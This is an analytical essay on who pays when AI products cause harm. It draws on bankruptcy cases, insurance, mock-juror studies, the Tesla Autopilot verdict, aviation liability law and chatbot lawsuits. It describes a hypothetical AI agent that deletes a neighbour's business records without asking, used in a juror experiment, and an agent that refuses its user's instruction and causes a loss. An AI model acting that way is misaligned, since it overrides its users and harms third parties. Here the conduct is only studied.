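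A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. In May 2026, this pause halted a suit by voice actors against the AI voice company Lovo, which listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The pause doesn't normally protect anyone other than the bankrupt company. The Texas Lawbook reports that families suing the bankrupt summer camp Camp Mystic asked the court to confirm that they could still pursue the individuals who own or run it.

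With an AI product, the obvious next company to sue is a solvent one elsewhere in the supply chain. For the families suing Character.AI, that was Google. In January, both companies agreed to settle several of the suits on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). Megan Garcia's case ended in October, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Families with later claims may have to show that Google was responsible for the chatbot or share whatever assets Character.AI has left.

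A buyer has bid more than $32 million for the app, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash, so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If valid claims came to $200 million, that cash would cover at most 22 cents on the dollar, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are generally paid first.

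Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so people with claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead of the buyer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract the buyer signed in November, when it was offering $10 million, required a court order that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. The app would continue under a new owner, and liability for those interactions would stay with a company that had little left except the money from the sale. This protection also helps creditors, because a buyer that had to answer for unknown claims would bid less.

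People who don't yet know they have a claim are in the weakest position. Rijo (2026) reports in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that the company removed a paragraph from an early draft of the sale rules that would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent. The company says that no data from under-18s' accounts will go to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but their chats could be the main evidence in a lawsuit, and someone will have to preserve them after the company closes.

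### When insurance would restore care

Insurance could give a small company's victims somebody to collect from and give the company a reason to be careful. For the app company with $1 million in assets, a policy covering the whole $100 million would cost at least $1 million, the expected harm. The company wouldn't buy it voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only $10,000. The law, a developer or a large customer would have to require the policy.

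Once the company has the policy, how careful it is depends on what the insurer can check. If a $100,000 safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can verify it, the premium falls by about $500,000, so the company installs the safeguard. Without verification, the premium stays the same and the company doesn't install it. Insurers could inspect logs, test the agent or require a delay on payments to new payees.

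Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion can make a wealthy company more careful because the company then pays for its own accidents. It doesn't give a company with few assets more reason to be careful, and people harmed by that company lose a source of payment. Other insurers have started to cover AI risks. In 2025 the insurance firm Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The assessment lets the insurer turn away unreliable tools.

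Such cover can disappear quickly. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* reports that by 1983 at least a dozen American insurers were offering pollution cover, with more than 40 others sharing the risk. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers had withdrawn and only about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, just two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants.

Even an insurer that can check everything may reward the wrong precautions, because it pays only for its customer's liability, not for all the harm. In the earlier choice between error checking and an approval prompt, error checking cut the developer's expected damages from $100 to $60, while the prompt cut them to $28.50 by moving most of the liability to users, so an insurer would offer a larger discount for the prompt. It would favour error checking only if its policy paid victims whoever was at fault,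 or if courts stopped treating the user's approval as a reason to reduce the developer's damages.

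## Whether courts and jurors put blame where the design points

An insurer that offers a discount for an approval prompt is betting that courts will hold the user's approval against the user. The earlier example assumed that courts would put 70% of the liability on users. In an American trial, jurors usually set that percentage, and they may not see the case as the product's designers did. Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human closest to the machine. The best-known verdict so far, against Tesla, also put most of the fault on the human, yet it would require the company to pay nearly twice the amount set as compensation for the whole loss.

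### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to what happens when an automated system fails and the blame falls on people who had little control over what it did. In her version the human absorbs the impact and the technology is protected. The developer's exposure to liability falls whether this happens "accidentally or intentionally", the two possibilities noted in a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

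A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still have done something wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after neither the car nor its backup driver braked in time. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on the driver's distraction. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She should have been watching the road, but Uber had built a car that failed to brake for a pedestrian and had relied on a bored driver to notice.

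Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people generally judge such crashes this way. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where one driver steered and a second monitored. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on responsibility for causing the death. When only one driver had made a mistake, they mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

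One comparison resembles a manufacturer's choice between a fully automated car and a supervised one. When the fully automated car hit a pedestrian, the car or its maker scored 75.6. When the car made the same mistake but a human was supposed to be monitoring it, the score fell to 59.5.

The gap between the blame ratings for the human and the machine was about 17 points in the first two studies but only about 3 in the last, which showed realistic news articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Even a small gap could save a manufacturer a lot of money, though, because a jury's percentages have to add up to 100 and these ratings didn't. In the last study, the machine scored about 66 and the human about 69. A jury that divided fault in those proportions would put roughly half on each, whereas a company with no human to share the blame might bear all of it.

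The results also give developers a reason to let the human make the final decision. Participants put most of the blame on a machine that overrode a careful driver and killed someone. People might also put most of the blame on a bank-account agent that refused its user's instruction and caused a loss, even if such refusals prevented losses overall.

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be lenient with manufacturers when both drivers erred, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. They also cautioned that real jurors would hear far more detail, some of it upsetting, than people reading a short hypothetical story.

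### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

In court, nobody can assign fault to the machine itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put there. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories, in which someone loses $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings online. A scammer uses one to persuade her husband that she has been kidnapped.
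- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gets a diet plan from an AI system for a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition and ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor first.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website. It deletes his neighbour's business records from a server they share, without asking.

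In each story a single company both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could change the percentages once more.

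Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one. Across all 389 valid judgments, 97 put some fault on the AI. This was much more common in the last two stories, where the company's product had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting records "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company that built it.

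Three participants first gave identical answers about the manuscript, then reassigned the AI's 15% share in different ways. The last column shows what the company would owe if each party paid only its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant 167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 |
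| Participant 099, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 |
| Participant 033, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 |

Participant 167 assigned all of the AI's fault to the company, as the law does when an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues use this allocation as the benchmark for their first measure, and count any noticeable shortfall as blame that has "leaked" to the user or the victim. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. In the other 26, the company took all or nearly all of the AI's share.

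Participant 099 increased everyone's share in proportion. American courts often do this when one of the parties at fault can't pay, so the second measure doesn't count it as leakage. It counts only cases like participant 033's, where the user's or victim's share rose by more than a proportional amount. That happened in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), excluding two in which the AI had originally received all the fault.

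These percentages count judgments in which some blame leaked, so they don't mean that 73% of the AI's blame moved. The higher figure is more useful for predicting a company's exposure, because in all those cases the company would pay less than if the law treated the AI's mistakes as the company's own. The lower figure is better evidence that people are unfair to users and victims. Participant 033's answer would also cut the author's total compensation from $90,000 to $75,000, though the author had done nothing new between the two phases.

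The experiment also suggests how a design might influence jurors. Participants said whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties had both unintentionally helped cause the harm, the one with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced this result about 58% of the time. Terms of use that require a user to supervise her agent give jurors a reason to say she should have prevented its mistake, and an approval prompt gives them a reason to say she could have.

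The same reasoning can count against a company that leaves a prompt out. In the data-loss story, the company could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files. One participant raised the company's share of the blame from 40% to 75% because of the missing guardrails, although this participant had failed the comprehension check. A prompt may therefore help a developer by removing an obvious criticism of the product and giving jurors a reason to criticize the user.

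In the weight-loss story, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the man who ignored the advice to see a doctor, and in one group 49 of 54 put none on the company. The specific warning may have protected the company, but the story also stated that the AI's diet was safe and that the friend's advice to fast did the damage, so the company might have escaped blame without any warning.

Knowing the financial consequences changed few answers. Some participants learned about rules with a threshold, such as one that makes a company pay everyone's share once it has at least 51% of the fault. Ten of their 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about one. The average shift was about 4 percentage points towards outcomes that favoured victims. One person raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, citing a promise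 about data safety that the story never mentioned. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless AI companies and users jointly liable without many jurors inventing fault to make the richer defendant pay. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim.

The leakage results come from only 74 people. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience of online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. The participants heard no lawyers and didn't deliberate. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Still, the pattern fits the earlier car experiments, and in both cases a company gained from having a person near the accident.

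### Doctors who overrule an AI

A warning from an AI system can also make jurors harsher towards the person who ignored it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was the same for every group, but different groups heard different things about the AI.

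| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they learn it makes errors. Publishing an AI product's error rates could therefore help the developer's customers in court.

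Earlier research suggests the same. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. They caution that in some other countries this judgment is made by court-appointed experts, who may react differently.

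Only the doctor was on trial in Bernstein's experiment, so it did not directly test how a jury would divide fault with the developer. The results do suggest that developers have a reason to make an AI system raise the alarm too often. The patient might sue the developer if the system misses a bleed, but if the system flags the bleed and the doctor dismisses the alert, the alert is evidence against the doctor. False alarms waste doctors' time and eventually teach them to ignore the alerts, but the developer bears little of that harm.

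Software can also make the doctor look more careful. In a follow-up experiment reported by Penn State, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, but only 53% sided against one who had read it twice and made the same mistake. A developer could build a second reading into its product and record it, although the record would help the doctor more than the developer. Nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

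### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

This should have been an easy case for blaming the driver, McGee. Tesla told its customers to stay alert, McGee admitted he hadn't, and Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The victims were third parties who hadn't accepted any terms or seen any warnings, but a jury could still blame McGee.

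In August 2025, jurors in a case over a fatal Autopilot crash put most of the blame where the design points, on the driver. They found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a full loss of about $129 million. The driver's share of the fault therefore reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million, or 1.9 times the full loss.

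Tesla's marketing helps explain why its warnings didn't protect it better. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports. Jurors also heard Elon Musk's public statements about the system. Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's later objection to this evidence, and Electrek (2026) agreed with her because Tesla had used such claims to sell the feature for years. A driver who believes that the car can handle the road has a reason to look away. If Tesla encouraged that belief, its instruction to stay alert looks more like a legal precaution than a safety measure.

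Tesla's handling of the crash data also hurt its credibility. The car had recorded sensor data just before the collision. Tesla said it didn't have the key data, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. The company called this an honest mistake, while the plaintiffs presented it as concealment. Nobody can say how much of the $200 million in punitive damages was for the marketing and how much was for the missing data, because juries don't itemise damages that way.

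Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its supporters there make three main arguments:

- The jury found the driver primarily responsible, so punishing Tesla has no legal basis, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026).
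- The verdict would create a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry, in the view of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups.
- If Tesla is liable at all, the court should cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. Florida's attorney general proposes this, with support from Alabama and Georgia, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

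A company can be a minor cause of one crash and still have behaved badly towards thousands of customers, but the foundation argues as if punishment depended on who was mostly to blame. The argument about safety features is stronger, because a jury that sees one crash may ignore what a feature would cost in every other car.

One verdict is a weak guide to the next, because California juries had cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. Since the Florida verdict, Tesla has avoided further jury trials by settling. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California, killing the driver and injuring his brother. Jurors would have considered Musk's marketing claims, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)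 that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The settlement terms are confidential, so other developers can't use them to estimate what such a claim is worth.

### What a developer can expect to save

These results can replace some of the guesswork in the earlier choice between error checking, which cost the developer $90 per 1,000 tasks, and an approval prompt, which cost it $33.50 if 70% of the liability moved to users. Let m be the share of liability that the prompt moves, q the chance that a claim ends in punitive damages, and k the size of those damages as a multiple of the harm. With the prompt, the developer's expected cost is

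$5 + $95 × (1 − m + qk).

The Florida jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, close to the 70% in the example. If jurors moved only half of the liability, as the ratings in the representative car study might suggest, the prompt would cost the developer $52.50 without punitive damages. That is still well below $90, so shifting blame can save the developer money even if jurors only partly accept its story.

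Punitive damages could reverse the result. In *Benavides*, they were about 1.55 times the full loss. At that ratio, and with 70% of the liability moved, the prompt becomes the more expensive choice once q, the chance of punitive damages, exceeds about 38%. Few claims reach a jury, and fewer lead to punitive damages, so q is probably far lower for most products. At 10%, the prompt would cost about $48.

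The cap that the three attorneys general want would make the prompt an even safer choice for the company. Because the cap depends on the company's own share of the compensation, shifting blame to the user would also lower the most the company could pay in punitive damages. In the example, q would have to exceed 66% before error checking became cheaper. Under the cap, Tesla would owe up to three times its share of the compensation in punitive damages, or about $128 million. That would bring its total to about $170 million, still more than the full loss.

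A developer can also influence q. If jurors learn, for example from an internal email, that a company added a prompt mainly to shift blame, they may punish it for that. None of these experiments tested this reaction, and the Florida jury had much stronger reasons for anger than a warning. Tesla's main problem was that it told buyers one thing and the court another, and the dispute over data made this worse. A developer could easily avoid both problems. If it calls its agent an assistant, describes its limits honestly, keeps its logs and asks for approval before every payment, a jury will have little reason to punish it, even if hardly anyone reads the prompts.

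## Whether moving liability to users reduces harm

A developer can move liability to users by persuading a jury to blame them, without making its product any safer. But users who expect to pay for their mistakes may become more careful, which would reduce harm. A short calculation separates the two effects.

### Splitting the developer's saving

Suppose a design change lowers expected harm from h₀ to h₁ and the developer's share of liability from s₀ to s₁. Its expected damages fall from s₀h₀ to s₁h₁, and the saving has two parts:

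s₀(h₀ − h₁) + h₁(s₀ − s₁).

A developer's damages can fall because its product does less harm or because liability moves to users. Suppose a product causes $100 of harm and the developer is liable for all of it. An approval prompt cuts the harm to $95 and the developer's share to 30%, so its damages fall by $71.50. Of that, $5 comes from less harm and $66.50 from moving liability to users. Error checking saves the developer $40, all from less harm.

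This split of the saving favors the developer because it values the prevented harm at the old share. At the new share of 30%, the prevented harm would be worth only $1.50 to the developer, and the other $70 would come from moving liability to users.

Either part can be negative. If the prompt made users so complacent that harm rose to $280, the first part would be −$180 and the second $196, so the developer would still save $16. The second part is negative when a company promises to refund its customers' losses, because the company takes on a larger share of them.

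The test leaves out three things that matter to everyone else. One is users' effort, such as the attention the prompt required, valued at $20.

Harm also depends on how much people use the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving self-driving cars in the US fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the miles driven grew 3.3-fold. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled. The rate may have fallen partly because the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025. Overall harm could still have fallen if the self-driving miles replaced more dangerous human driving.

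If h is measured from complaints or lawsuits, the test also misses harm that nobody claims for. Suppose an agent causes $100 of harm with or without an approval prompt, but claims fall from $80 to $60 with the prompt because people who pressed "approve" assume the loss was their own fault. A company that looked only at claims would conclude that the prompt had prevented a quarter of the harm.

### Small aircraft after 1994

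The best evidence that moving liability to users can work comes from small planes. Before 1994, American owners could sue a manufacturer over almost any plane it had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

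*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue. Moving liability to users usually leads them to take more care and manufacturers to take less. Here the manufacturers had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so any fall in accidents at the cutoff probably came from changes in how owners and pilots behaved.

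In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, and allowed for the model, the year of manufacture and the way accident risk normally changes with age. They found that losing the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%. The reduction is 13.6% in the published paper, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

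Several checks support the result. Planes that turned 18 after the law had passed showed a similar fall. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. Comparing only 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones gave a fall of about 15%, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners and pilots seem to have made many small changes. They flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal, and retired more of their old planes. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, since the planes in those accidents should be fairly typical. After the law, exempt planes in this group were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their crews were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn seat belts.

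It is less clear how much serious harm the law prevented. In the working paper, minor accidents fell by close to 100%, which is implausible, while serious ones showed no clear change. The paper's estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the rest, which this breakdown doesn't support. In a later summary, Tabarrok wrote that major accidents without a mechanical failure also declined. Some of the improvement came from pilots flying less, and accident figures don't include what they gave up by doing so.

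### Why users of AI may not act like pilots

Pilots are licensed and train regularly, can tell which flights are risky, and have a strong personal interest in avoiding crashes. Helland and Tabarrok caution that consumers in other markets might not respond the same way, because aviation is heavily regulated and its customers have plenty of safety information.

Pilots can reduce their risk by avoiding night flights, but the woman with the bill-paying agent has no similar precaution because a forged invoice looks like any other bill. She may not know that she is liable, whereas pilots' associations lobbied for the 1994 law. Even professional software testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

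Programmers have more in common with pilots than most users do, because they can keep backups, deny an agent access to live systems and test its work before using it. Moving some liability to programmers could reduce harm if it made them take these precautions more often. It would reduce harm less if moved to household users whose only real precaution is to stop using the agent.

The aircraft law also moved liability later than AI terms of service do. It kept manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, so they still had a reason to design new planes safely, and it let injured people who hadn't been aboard sue as before. An AI developer's terms move liability to the user on the first day, while the developer can still change the product every week. Users might become 11% more careful while the developer became less careful. The aircraft study couldn't detect a drop in the manufacturer's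 care because it held the design fixed, but the American study of parent companies and pollution measured something similar and found that emissions rose.

### What stronger liability for makers can cost

The same industry shows how making manufacturers pay can backfire. Liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, according to Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*. They estimate that these costs reduced sales of new planes by 90%, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to home-built planes, which are more dangerous. Liability was probably not the only reason sales collapsed, so they may have overestimated its effect. Similarly, an AI user who can't afford a well-supported agent can download a free model and run it with no safeguards.

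Suppliers can also leave a market. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, according to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*. DuPont won them all, but Galasso and Luo report that this took ten years and cost over $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars in revenue DuPont had received from the implants.

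DuPont stopped supplying materials for all permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of polymer suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and the rest demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer could pay. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers had not changed their policies. Implant patenting was about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been. The suppliers' own polymer patents didn't fall significantly, so almost all the damage was to the companies they had stopped serving.

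This suggests a risk in rules that would make model developers liable for every app built on their models. A developer might refuse to serve medical start-ups if the fees were small and a single lawsuit could cost millions. If effects are divided only into less harm and relocation, this withdrawal would be counted entirely as less harm, because an app that was never built can't injure anyone. The patients it could have helped would be left out.

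A model developer that hosts and updates its model, however, has more influence over its customers' apps than a polymer supplier like DuPont has over a finished implant.

Moderate liability seems to have done less damage to innovation. Brookings describes Viscusi and Moore's study of large American manufacturers, which found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research unless those costs were exceptionally high. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that leading medical device companies introduced fewer new products in the affected categories after lawsuits, but their patenting did not slow. None of these studies counted injuries, so they can't establish whether the missing products would have reduced or increased harm.

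Manufacturers sometimes make products safer even after escaping liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital revealed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans. The courts cleared the scanner makers because the hospitals had set up the machines wrongly. Yet patents on radiation safety more than doubled relative to patents on other diagnostic imaging technology, and manufacturers added dose displays, alerts and a scanning method that needed far less radiation.

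Hospitals had started asking for safer scanners after heavy press coverage of the accidents. This fits the price argument, but the buyers, though medical professionals, learned about the danger only through a scandal.

### Driverless taxis and supervised cars

Waymo and Tesla offer a rough comparison, because Waymo can't blame its customer for a crash, while Tesla can when an owner is using its supervised system. Tesla's submission to European regulators, *Article 39*, calls a car's automation level "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility".

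By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. Waymo chose the method, but it compares the cars with people driving on similar streets in the same cities. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the many that drivers never report.

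Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large difference. They read federal reports of automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

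Insurance data look even better for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. But these are liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault and are closer to a measure of Waymo's exposure than of total harm. Teoh and colleagues found a similar gap. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

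Removing the customer's responsibility doesn't by itself make a car safe. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's own taxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. That is about four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for an average driver. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because companies must report scrapes that most people would ignore. If only 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to involve the police, as in the IIHS sample, that would leave three, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

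Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving, about an eighth of the rate for the average US driver, who has one per 660,000 miles, according to The Next Web. In a June letter to the federal road safety regulator, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of a broader group, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Tesla acknowledges that its national average has limitations, but says the towing data best match its definition of a major collision.

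Tesla's European submission offers a fairer comparison, between supervised driving and manual driving in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with supervised driving, depending on the type of road. That makes it about 1.7 to 3.2 times as safe, far less than the eightfold advantage. Tesla also says it couldn't control for traffic, weather or time of day. Owners may switch the system on when the driving is easy.

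| | Waymo in the IIHS study | Tesla's supervised system in its European submission |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | City streets in four areas, without freeways | Highways and local roads across North America, wherever owners chose to use it |
| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Major collisions that the car's own systems detected |
| Comparison | All human drivers in the same areas | Teslas that people drove manually |
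| Who analysed the data | Outside researchers, using mileage from Waymo | Tesla |

The rules for counting crashes can shift blame to the driver. According to the senators' letter, Tesla attributes a crash to its system only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software steers badly and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla's statistics can count the crash as manual driving.

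Research on other brands is less encouraging. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes, though newer systems can do far more, so this finding may not apply to Tesla. Companies reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*), but nobody can tell whether the risk had risen without knowing how many miles were driven that month.

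Waymo's cars probably reduce harm, but liability is only one possible reason. Waymo also uses more sensors than Tesla, keeps to areas it has mapped and maintains its own fleet. The figures for supervised driving are too weak to show whether holding drivers liable has made anyone safer.

Emergency braking allows a cleaner comparison between a machine that acts and one that leaves the last step to a person. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that systems that only warn the driver reduce rear-end crashes by 27%, while those that also brake automatically reduce them by half. The warning achieves more than half of the benefit because it appears rarely, at the moment of danger, and the driver knows what to do, advantages that most approval prompts lack.

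### What chatbot companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after parents sued over the deaths of teenagers. Questions from regulators, legislators and journalists also put pressure on the companies, but the changes came soon enough after the lawsuits to suggest that liability played a part.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. The company then added more prominent notices that its characters were not real people, a separate model for teenagers, and activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls a month later. It has also retrained ChatGPT to respond better to distress and started predicting which users are under 18.

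| Change | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's notices that characters aren't real | Mostly relocation | Many users already know this, and an attachment can form anyway |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Mostly less harm on the service | It removes the risky use instead of asking teenagers to be careful |
| OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT | Less harm, if it works outside tests | It protects users who take no precautions |
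| OpenAI's age prediction | Mostly less harm | It can apply protections even if a teenager gives a false age |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Both | They can help a parent step in, but also give the company somebody else to blame |

Character.AI lost users through its ban, and a company that only wanted to shift blame could have done so without losing as many. But some teenagers will claim to be adults, and the company could then argue that they had misused the service. Others will move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so the ban could reduce harm on Character.AI by more than it reduces harm to teenagers overall.

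OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features, and OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Such an alert might have helped Adam Raine's parents, who didn't know what he was discussing with ChatGPT. Parents who never set up the controls get none of these protections, but OpenAI could point to their inaction in court.

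Suppose parental controls prevent half of the harm in families that use them, and a tenth of families do. Harm falls from $100 to $95. If courts then put 20% of the liability on parents, OpenAI pays $24 less, $5 because there is less harm and $19 because parents bear that share. If every teenager's account had equally effective protections by default, harm would fall to $50, and there would be little reason to blame parents. These numbers are invented, but the share of families using the controls clearly matters as much as how well the controls work.

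The public data mostly concern what the chatbots say. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and it didn't measure what happened to real users. Neither company appears to have published evidence that its changes reduced self-harm.

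### Data that would settle the doubtful cases

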